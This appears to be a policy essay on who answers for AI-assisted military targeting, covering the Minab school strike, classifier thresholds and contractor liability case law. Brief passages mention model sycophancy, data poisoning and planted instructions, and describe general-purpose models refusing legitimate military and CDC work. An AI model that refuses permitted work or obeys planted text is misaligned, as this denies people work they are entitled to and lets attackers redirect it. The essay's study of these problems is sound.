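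Some controls have since returned. Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and it has found some anomalies, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. In a June memo, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, reminded his commanders of their duty to protect civilians. He wrote of adversaries who target schools and hospitals, "We will never fight that way." In October his headquarters held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. Neither the memo nor the symposium restores the staff who used to do this work.

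### Who answered for the school

Hegseth told reporters in March that Trump was deciding "what the outcome will be, what the end state is". He had also said that Trump had personally granted the troops their authority. By that account, he and Trump were plainly responsible for the war and its loose rules.

They were less forthcoming about the school. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that American missiles had hit it. On 7 March, after Reuters reported that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, Trump said the strike was "done by Iran". Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In July Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had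 happened. A White House spokeswoman responded to the UN mission by saying that the Human Rights Council had achieved nothing and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

The investigation into the Iran school strike, which might have settled the question, was nearly finished months before the November 2026 midterm elections. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the vote at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, said the United States should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force the report's release.

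Members of Congress had trouble finding out about the war in other ways. According to the Russian site 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), The Atlantic reported that a Pentagon memo of 3 March had ended support for their visits to the region unless Hegseth personally approved them. Officials refused requests from a Democratic and a Republican senator. Hegseth and Caine stopped holding press conferences after early May. The Pentagon mostly offered numbers, such as 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks, and a count of targets would include the school.

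Voters did punish the administration for the war. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Vice President JD Vance said, "The reason we lost is the war," according to AFP's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. But AFP attributes voters' anger mainly to rising prices, especially for energy, after Iran partly blocked the Strait of Hormuz. An election is an imprecise way to hold a government accountable for a war, and voters who wanted to judge the targeting had to rely on leaks.

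Hegseth has kept his post so far. After the election, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced articles of impeachment against him, one of which concerned the dismantling of civilian protections. The House voted 211 to 204 to send them to a committee, according to *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* in the Tehran Times, an Iranian paper with an obvious interest in the matter. In late November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not said publicly why its missiles hit the school.

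## What changes when the expert is a company?

After the failed raid in Yemen, General Votel, an officer who answered to the government, told the Senate that he was responsible. Palantir, by contrast, had sold the government a product, and after the Minab strike it said that it was not responsible for the data its software had used. That product reportedly contained an AI model from a second company, Anthropic. Anthropic was the developer, the company that builds and trains an AI system, and the military was the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

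Developers are experts, as officers are, but they lack most of the other features that were supposed to make an officer's autonomy safe.

### Officers and developers

| | Officer corps | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of expertise | Planning and running operations | Building, training and testing models |
| Tie to the state | Oath | Contract |
| Discipline | Orders, courts martial, dismissal | Lost contracts, lawsuits, regulation |
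| Number of clients | One | Many, mostly outside government |
| Freedom to leave | Limited, especially in wartime | Wide, within the terms of the contract |
| Sight of how the work is used | Close | Poor on classified networks |

An officer corps serves only the state, but a developer has thousands of customers and obligations to its investors. No professional body can bar it from training models. Its staff may care deeply about their country or about safety, but the government cannot count on a profession to maintain those commitments.

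The government's main sanction against a company is to take its business elsewhere. After the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply the US military, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). A president cannot hire a second officer corps, so competition gives the government a power over AI developers that it lacks over generals. But using that power takes time. The military used Claude against Iran less than 24 hours after Trump announced that federal agencies must stop using it, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech.

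The Pentagon has also tried to punish Anthropic by labelling it a supply chain risk, and judges have disagreed about whether it may do so. *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a ruling for the company in August, while Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes how a split appeals panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude.

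The military may lose access to a model when its developer ends a contract, whereas it keeps its army when an officer resigns. Eisenhower's threat to go home in 1944 was extraordinary for a wartime general, but a company can make a similar threat in an ordinary contract negotiation.

The last row of the table differs from Feaver's model, in which the agent is the better informed party. A developer knows more than the military about the AI model but much less about its use, because classified information stays on the government's own networks. Anthropic told an appeals court in April 2026 that it could not manipulate Claude once the military had deployed it on those networks. This should reassure a government that fears sabotage, but it also means the company may never learn that its model is failing.

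### Knowing the model and knowing the operation

A developer's expertise is in how a model behaves and how it fails, which an officer may not learn even in twenty years of choosing targets. Paul Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by CNAS, the Washington think tank where he works, lists several kinds of failure. Language models make things up. They can also be sycophantic, which in military use might mean selecting reports that confirm what an analyst already believes about the enemy. An adversary can corrupt the training data, or plant text that a model treats as an instruction.

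Testing a model teaches an engineer very little about how to run an operation, which includes judging whether a bridge matters this week, what the enemy will do once it is destroyed, and how long troops can wait for better information.

The US Army's Patriot air defence system is an example of what can happen when officers have only the second kind of knowledge. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Humans were involved in both decisions, but Scharre says automation contributed to their failure to understand how the system worked. After the second incident, the military effectively stopped using Patriot for the rest of the invasion.

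Neither the company nor the military can just learn the other's job, because many failures depend on both the model and the place where it is used. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that misidentifies civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain. The developer knows which terrain was in the training data but may not know where the next war will be. The military, which knows where it is going, may not know that the training images came from somewhere else. Sharing this information is harder because the military classifies its operations and the company guards its training methods.

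People disagree about whose tests should count. The Internet Governance Project thinks companies know their own systems best and often notice risks sooner than governments do. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls the companies' capability evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, a weak substitute for established military testing. Military tests establish whether a system is fit for a particular purpose, which a general test of a model's abilities cannot do. But a military test designed for radars or missiles may not cover sycophancy, so a sensible deployer would want both kinds of test.

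A developer's knowledge of its own model also has limits. Engineers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it does, and rare failures are hard to find this way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many tests without a failure would justify releasing a model, assuming that it is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. It would take 915 tests if the harm would occur once in 100 uses, but 92,097 if it would occur once in 10,000. A military that runs a system on 100,000 objects will encounter failures of the rarer kind.

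AI companies may overstate how far their expertise extends, as the airmen of 1941 did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that current models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. His company is well placed to know how often a model errs. But how many errors are too many depends partly on what the weapon is for and what the alternative is, and Anthropic has no special expertise in either.

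### What stays in the model after delivery

A president who dislikes a general's plan can question him and change his orders. But an AI supplier has already built many of its decisions into the model by the time the military receives it.

Training is the least visible way a company influences military decisions. Engineers choose the data and decide which answers to reward, and the resulting tendencies affect every later use of the model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put several off-the-shelf language models in charge of simulated military crises and found that their targeting behaviour differed systematically. Behaviour in a real war could be different, but the finding suggests that a procurement office choosing between suppliers may also be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how much risk its model will tend to take.

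Defaults are the settings a system uses until somebody changes them, such as how many options to show a commander and in what order. A busy headquarters will leave most of them unchanged.

Refusals are easier to notice. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, found that general-purpose models refuse many legitimate military questions. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic's precautions against biological weapons hindered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which studies pathogens. The group calls technology a "crude instrument" for controlling behaviour, because a refusal built into a model takes little account of who is asking and why. An officer who misunderstood an order about pathogens could ask someone to clarify it.

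### How much error is acceptable?

Some of an engineer's choices look purely technical but are also moral because they involve what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples are a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should demand much more certainty about the drug for ethical reasons.

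The planners of AWPD-1 made a judgement of this kind when they settled for a 90 percent chance of hitting each target. Their formula would have required twice as many bombs for a 99 percent chance, and nearly all the extra bombs would have landed on something other than the target.

One objection is that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of 0.8 already means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.8. This reply is not very satisfying, because a small mistake in a reported probability may do far less harm than a wrong decision. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for experts who advise governments. The objection is weaker still for an automatic alarm, which has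 to go off or stay silent, so someone has to decide in advance how much certainty should trigger it.

Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), finds value judgements earlier in the process as well. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats different doses of dioxin and examined their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. If a scientist calls too many doubtful slides healthy, the government may regulate dioxin too weakly, and if he calls too many cancerous, it may burden industry needlessly. The people who label pictures to train a targeting model face similar choices, such as whether a blurred shape on a pickup truck is a gun or a length of pipe.

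Douglas considers whether others could take responsibility for the consequences of scientists' errors. Overseers could do so only if they followed the research at every stage and had the power to change it, which would cost the scientists much of their autonomy. Sometimes only the scientists can see the danger. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was infinitesimal. Stimson could save Kyoto because he understood what destroying a city meant, but he would hardly have thought to ask whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

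If Douglas is right, experts who want autonomy must accept some responsibility for what happens when they are wrong, which is a problem for Huntington's bargain. But they need not decide everything. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that people outside the company developing an AI system must set its acceptable failure rate before testing begins. A parliament or ministry could do that, even though it could not supervise every decision about a blurred truck.

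### A search for 200 targets

Suppose a military uses a classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories, to find missile launchers in aerial pictures. The pictures show 100,000 objects, of which 200 are launchers. The classifier finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects.

1. It flags 0.90 × 200 = 180 real targets and misses 20.
2. It also flags 0.01 × 99,800 = 998 objects that are not targets.
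3. That makes 1,178 flags, of which 180 ÷ 1,178, or about 15 percent, are right.

A salesman could truthfully call this classifier 99 percent accurate, because it sorts 98,982 of the 100,000 objects correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99.8 percent accurate.

Many of the program's flags are wrong because targets are rare in this region. On a battlefield where 20,000 of the 100,000 objects were real targets, the same program would flag 18,000 of them and 800 other objects, so about 96 percent of its flags would be right. The developer cannot say how far to trust a flag without knowing the setting, which the deployer chooses.

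The threshold is a separate choice. A typical classifier gives each object a score and flags those above the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed targets. Suppose a stricter threshold would find 70 percent of the targets and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of other objects.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets flagged | 180 | 140 |
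| Real targets missed | 20 | 60 |
| Other objects flagged | 998 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 58% |

The original threshold catches 40 more launchers but raises 898 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra launcher. It is the better choice only if missing a launcher is more than about 22 times as bad as raising a false alarm. An engineer can measure everything in the table except how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses the same kind of ratio to decide whether to release a model.

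If a flag only sends an analyst to look at a picture, it is worth checking 22 false alarms to find one more launcher that might fire at a city. If a flag leads straight to an attack, the original threshold would mean attacking 22 farm trucks or water tanks to destroy one more launcher. A threshold that is right for the first use could be monstrous for the second, even though the software is the same.

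An engineer at the developer is often the first person to choose the threshold at which a system flags something as a target. One common default is to flag anything that is more likely than not to be a target, which makes sense only if missing a target is as bad as flagging something that isn't one. The engineer may never have thought of setting the threshold as a moral choice, and an officer who keeps the default may not know that anyone made such a choice.

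The developer should answer for the accuracy of the 90 percent and 1 percent figures and for saying where it measured them. It should also answer for the threshold if it prevents the deployer from changing it. The deployer should answer for the setting in which it uses the system, for any threshold it could have changed, and for what its people do after a flag. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that international law already requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Whether a court could hold anyone liable for a mistake is a separate question.

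The acceptable ratio of missed launchers to harmed civilians is a political matter, like Churchill's ceiling of 10,000 French deaths. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if regulation does not settle such questions, developers or deployers will. A minister can set a limit and require commanders to ask before exceeding it, as the War Cabinet did for French railway yards. A commander could object that no minister can fix one ratio for a whole war, since a launcher aimed at a city is worth more risk than an empty one, but the requirement to ask leaves room for such exceptions.

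These responsibilities are harder to separate when the classifier performs worse than expected. If unfamiliar terrain raised the false alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent, the system would flag 2,994 harmless objects, and fewer than 6 percent of its flags would be correct. Nobody would have chosen that result, but the military chose where to use the system and the developer chose the training data, so each could blame the other with some justification.

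Human review is the usual safeguard, but it takes a lot of work. At three minutes a flag, one analyst would need about 59 hours to review the original 1,178 flags, and would reject most of them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress can deplete, so that sometimes the sound decision is to take a nap. Tired reviewers may also defer to the machine, a habit known as automation bias. There is little direct evidence of how soldiers behave in this situation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an attempt to gather some, in which West Point cadets and comparable civilians had to identify a hypothetical target with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

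### Machine prediction and human judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make the best-known proposal for dividing the work. They break a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, which in war includes setting the objectives and the rules of engagement. AI makes prediction cheaper, and they argue that this makes human judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

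They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are scarce and the goals are in dispute. Intelligence work has plenty of data but needs difficult judgements, so people and machines have to work together. They see the danger in combining a clear goal with poor data, as when a weapon fires on civilians by mistake. A longer version of the argument, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), also concludes that AI will make people more important in war.

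Under this division, the company supplies predictions and the military supplies judgement, but the company also supplies some of the judgement, because the classifier's threshold is built into the product. The threshold is a judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, since it weighs one error against another. They recognise that this can happen. In medicine, they write, an AI developer could specify in advance what follows from a diagnosis and leave the doctor little to do. They call it an "open question" who makes such judgements and when. Their theory explains why humans still matter, but not whether those humans should work for the army or the company.

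Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect judgement to spread through the military, so that even junior personnel weigh political considerations, while civilians get drawn into technical detail. They acknowledge the danger that "everyone is responsible, and no one is." If this happens, Cohen's unequal dialogue would have to cover software as well as campaign plans.

More recent systems make their division harder to apply. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) considers language-model agents that combine intelligence from many sources. Such an agent might reduce 300 reports on a village to one page. Leaving out a report about a school officially counts as data handling, but it may settle the decision before a commander sees anything. The paper argues that human approval of the final step doesn't make up for this, because the person approving sees only what is left, and that the engineers'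 judgement during development doesn't either, because it is too far from the outcome. The point about final approval is stronger, since a commander could still ask for the original reports but would need some reason to be suspicious.

### Meaningful human command

Many governments and campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, usually meaning that a person can supervise the machine and intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too restrictive, because constant supervision needs a radio link that the enemy can jam and slows down a machine that is useful for its speed. The paper proposes that a commander instead state the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and let the machine work out how to proceed.

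The idea comes from mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army, in which commanders give subordinates a goal and let them choose how to reach it. The idea is close to Huntington's division between politician and officer, with the commander in the politician's place and a machine in the officer's.

They illustrate it with a fictional rescue. A soldier needs surgery and no aircraft can reach him, so his commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander chooses the middle one for speed and concealment. He orders the vehicle to notify him of any change of route that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message asking for guidance does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves when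 he hears of it, and the soldier arrives alive.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and a human driver would probably have done the same. But the vehicle exceeded its delegated limit because its software allowed that when communications failed. That rule came from the people who had designed, trained and certified the system months before, not from the commander in the story. It is a good rule for an ambulance, but most people would want an armed vehicle to do the opposite and hold fire when it loses contact. Choosing between these rules means deciding which error is worse, as does setting the classifier's threshold.

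The proposal says that designers and soldiers must work closely together and that commanders need realistic training with the machines. It also argues that there is always a chain of human responsibility, and places accountability with the military unit as a whole. That suits a unit's own mistakes, but an engineer who wrote a bad rule for when communications are lost is not in the unit, and no colonel can relieve him of his post. The engineer has made one of the commander's decisions without holding responsibility, authority or accountability, which Australian doctrine, quoted in the paper, lists among the elements of command.

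### Decision sovereignty

The third proposal begins with the supplier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) responds to the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of any decision that AI supports.

| Element | What the state controls | In the search for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Whether a flag can lead to an attack |
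| Routing | Which model or person handles a task | Whether a second analyst checks each flag |
| Version | When to update, replace or restore a model | Whether to install an update before an offensive |
| Constraint | Refusals, permitted uses and when to refer a case upward | The threshold |
| Audit | Records of data, models and decisions | Who can look up an object's score |
| Action | Final approval | Who orders the strike |

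A supplier can limit a military in at least five ways without giving it orders or having bad intentions. It can build restrictions into the model or the contract, change the model's behaviour with an update, or withdraw the service or threaten to. It can also withhold information the military needs to work out why a model refused a request. Finally, officers may get used to a model's limits and plan around them without noticing.

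Their remedy is to treat models as replaceable parts. The state would own the software that sends the model tasks, checks its answers, keeps records and requires a human to approve any serious action. If one supplier withdrew, the military could switch to another's model.

This would work well for the classifier. The developer would deliver a score for each object. The state would set the threshold in its own software and record who set it, so the officer in charge could no longer say that the threshold came with the product.

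It would work less well for language models. Outer software can block a model's answer, but it cannot make the model give an answer it withholds or restore a report the model left out of a summary. Replacing the model would bring in another company's training choices, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* suggests that these may differ in important ways. A military that keeps an old version to avoid unexpected changes also misses the developer's corrections.

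The evidence for the scheme is thin. Wei and Shu say their argument is conceptual and untested, and they are promoting a design of their own, the Energetic Paradigm, whose workings they keep secret. They also treat every limit a supplier sets as a loss of control, although suppliers set some limits to warn users about failures they understand best. Whether a company may insist on such limits is a separate dispute.

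Armed forces that cannot build their own models may well hire a contractor such as Palantir to write the surrounding software, and then a company other than the model's developer would choose the defaults. Even if government engineers wrote the software, state control would not by itself produce political responsibility. A ministry could set the threshold in secret, and voters would know no more about it than if an engineer at the developer had set it.

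## Who answers when a contractor's system is involved in killing the wrong people?

A colonel cannot dismiss an engineer whose software rule turned out badly, but the victims or their families can try to sue the engineer's company. In the best-known attempt, relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the US government and the contractors that had built Aegis, the air defence system on the cruiser USS Vincennes. The Vincennes had mistaken the airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

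### What the crew of the Vincennes saw

The US Navy was in the Gulf to protect Kuwaiti tankers from Iranian attack during the Iran-Iraq War. That morning Iranian gunboats reportedly fired on the Vincennes' helicopter. The ship pursued them into Iranian waters and was still fighting them when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used, and flew towards the ship on its way to Dubai.

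Aegis combines radar with equipment that interrogates an aircraft's transponder by radio. The Airbus was replying in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But an operator also saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and he mistakenly announced that the contact was an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the Mode II signal might have come from another aircraft. His reason was that the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically as it flew away from the airport, so the operator had to move the search window by hand.

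The crew also misread the airliner's altitude. It was climbing, and Aegis recorded this correctly, but when it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a sailor began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire.

Crowe called this "by far the most puzzling mistake", and the navy's inquiry could not fully explain it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that stress and fixation on the task might have made the crew unconsciously distort the data. Later analysts have suggested another cause. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and the airliner's changed during its short flight. The old number then went to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who called up that number would have read the other aircraft's altitude.

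The Pentagon's first public account was wrong too. Crowe had said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Crowe concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed", and pointed out that nobody had advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. By that finding, the sensors were not at fault, but the design could still have been poor. The crew had to work out from changing numbers whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, during a gun battle in which the ship at one point heeled over in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. Crowe himself recommended more "human engineering" of the displays, and suggested looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large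 screens. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Crowe's defence of Rogers is convincing about the pressure Rogers was under. He had less than five minutes to decide, and nobody on the aircraft answered his warnings. Crowe's claim that Iran bore the main responsibility is harder to accept, because it depended partly on Iran having started the gun battle, which some critics accused the US Navy of provoking. No one lost rank or command. One officer received a private letter of censure, but Carlucci ordered it withdrawn.

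The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. The 1996 agreement settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The payment was *ex gratia*, meaning that the United States paid voluntarily and admitted no legal liability.

### Why the families lost in court

Relatives had already tried American courts. In *Nejad v. United States*, Judge Wallace Tashima dismissed a suit against the government and 12 contractors because he thought it raised a political question that courts should not decide. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), where Judge Stephen Reinhardt wrote that courts could hear a claim for damages over a military operation. The families in *Koohi* still lost, for other reasons.

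Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave broad consent to suits over negligence in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but excluded claims arising from the armed forces' "combatant activities" in "time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but Reinhardt held that a deliberate series of significant armed clashes was enough to count as "time of war", and that the exception applied whether the crew had been careful or careless.

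He gave three reasons for the exception. The threat of liability makes people cautious, and Congress did not want troops to be cautious when they might need to be bold. War also kills and injures countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few whom American forces harmed by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harm they did while defending their own lives.

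The manufacturers had no immunity of their own, but Reinhardt ruled that the exception also barred the claims against them. In his view, neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against. Holding the builders of Aegis liable would create a duty Congress had meant to exclude.

Reinhardt's three reasons fit a captain in combat much better than a manufacturer. Engineers design a display in an office over several years, and Congress has no obvious reason to want them bold instead of careful. A better defence of the ruling is that Rogers chose to fire, so a court judging the display would also have had to judge his decision. But the families alleged that defects in Aegis had contributed to that decision, and no court ever examined whether they had.

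### The escape hatch and the air conditioner

Six days before the Vincennes fired, the Supreme Court had given military suppliers a separate defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards.

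The Tort Claims Act protects the government's discretionary choices, including its choice of a helicopter design. The Court reasoned that lawsuits against a manufacturer over the same design would defeat this protection, partly because the company would pass the cost on to the government. A supplier can therefore avoid state-law liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions.

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
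2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The third condition removes a company's incentive to hide a danger in order to win the contract. The defence generally fails if the government bought a stock product, or if its specifications did not cover the feature that caused the harm. In the Court's example, a contract specifies only the cooling capacity of an air conditioner. The manufacturer can meet that specification and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so the contract does not excuse leaving the feature out.

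### What is a precise specification for a trained model?

A trained model has no equivalent of the drawing that shows which way a hatch opens. The developer can hand over the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produces, but an official who approves them is not choosing any particular behaviour and probably could not say what most of the numbers do. This matters because a federal appeals court held in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) that a rubber stamp does not count as government approval of a design.

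The military can specify results instead. A contract for the missile-launcher classifier might require it to find 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of other objects. These numbers are precise, but like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, they specify only a result. The company still chooses the training data and the method, so if it used too few pictures of farm trucks, it was not following a government instruction.

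The second condition, conformity, would also have odd results here. If the classifier flags a farm truck, that may be one of the false alarms the contract allows. If a pilot then bombed the truck, the company could say its product had worked as agreed. That would be harder to argue if the false alarm rate rose to 3 percent in unfamiliar terrain, unless the contract promised 1 percent only for the terrain in the tests.

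The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about. A developer that tests its model less has less to disclose, so the duty gives it little reason to look for rare failures. It does reward a developer for disclosing the failures it finds, because if the company warns that the model often mistakes trucks for launchers and the military uses it anyway, the company can argue that the military accepted the risk.

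The table shows how *Boyle* might apply to three purchases. These are predictions from its reasoning, not decided cases.

| What the military buys | Nearest comparison | Company's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model sold to everyone | A stock product | Little protection |
| A classifier that must meet an accuracy target | The air conditioner | Little protection for choices the contract left open |
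| A classifier whose threshold officials set after testing | The escape hatch | Good protection over the threshold |

An update could weaken even the strongest of these positions, because officials approved the old version's behaviour and the new version may behave differently. Removing a refusal from the system could strengthen a company's position if the military had asked for this in writing and understood the likely consequences.

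### What *Hencely* changed

After *Boyle*, several appeals courts gave much wider protection to companies working alongside troops in war zones. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Virginia, barred state-law tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) against contractors over combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military's instructions.

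The Supreme Court rejected it by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative employed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, detonated a suicide vest there, killing five other people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

Nayeb worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company that provided services on the base. The US Army had known about his past links with the Taliban and approved him anyway, under a policy of hiring Afghans to help the country's economy and government. The Army's contract and base rules required Fluor to supervise him. Army investigators found that Fluor had lent him tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb, and had left him unescorted for nearly an hour on the day of the attack.

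Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that Hencely's suit could go ahead. Federal law protects a contractor only when its conduct can fairly count as the military's own conduct or decision. The army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave one unsupervised. Thomas thought the contract was like the one for the air conditioner, because the government had left the harmful conduct up to the company, or had even forbidden it.

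Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that states have no business regulating security on a base in a war zone. He also objected that, under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the army was partly at fault, since Hencely cannot sue the army. Fluor has said it will blame the army at trial. A jury could therefore have to judge the decision to let Nayeb onto the base, and the lawyers could demand secret documents as evidence.

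Alito's objection would be stronger in a case about an AI system. Suppose a model recommended a target because a military database wrongly listed a school as a barracks. The developer would blame the database, the military would blame the model, and most of the evidence would be secret. A court might make the developer pay for an error that was mostly the military's, or dismiss the case because neither side could show what had happened.

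Companies can protect themselves by charging more or by asking the government to promise to cover their losses. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider their prices and risks. Congress could also pass a law to protect them, as it already has for contractors in atomic weapons testing. A Congressional Research Service legal summary (2026) lists that option, along with narrower protection or none. It notes that *Hencely* also displaced similar rules in two other appeals courts.

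*Hencely* does not clearly overturn *Koohi*. Thomas's test would help a plaintiff who showed that the manufacturer alone had chosen a bad display. But Reinhardt's ruling also depended on the idea that nobody owed the passengers a duty of care, and Hencely was an American soldier, not someone the military had directed force against. A family in Minab that sued an AI company would still have to overcome that part of *Koohi*, even if it proved that a model had contributed to the strike.

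Thomas also wrote that states can regulate federal contractors like any other company unless a federal statute prevents it. This could matter to AI developers, because states have begun to sue them. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case does not concern military use, but a decision about the precautions an AI company owes the public could influence cases that do.

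### The Patriot shootings

*Koohi* would be a poor fit for the aircrew killed by Patriot missiles in 2003, because they were on the same side as the batteries that fired. On 23 March an American battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had identified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

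A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Its transponder had probably failed. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. They also lacked communications equipment that could have given them a wider picture of air traffic.

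In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected, when a crew would have no time to examine each target. But in 2003 the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

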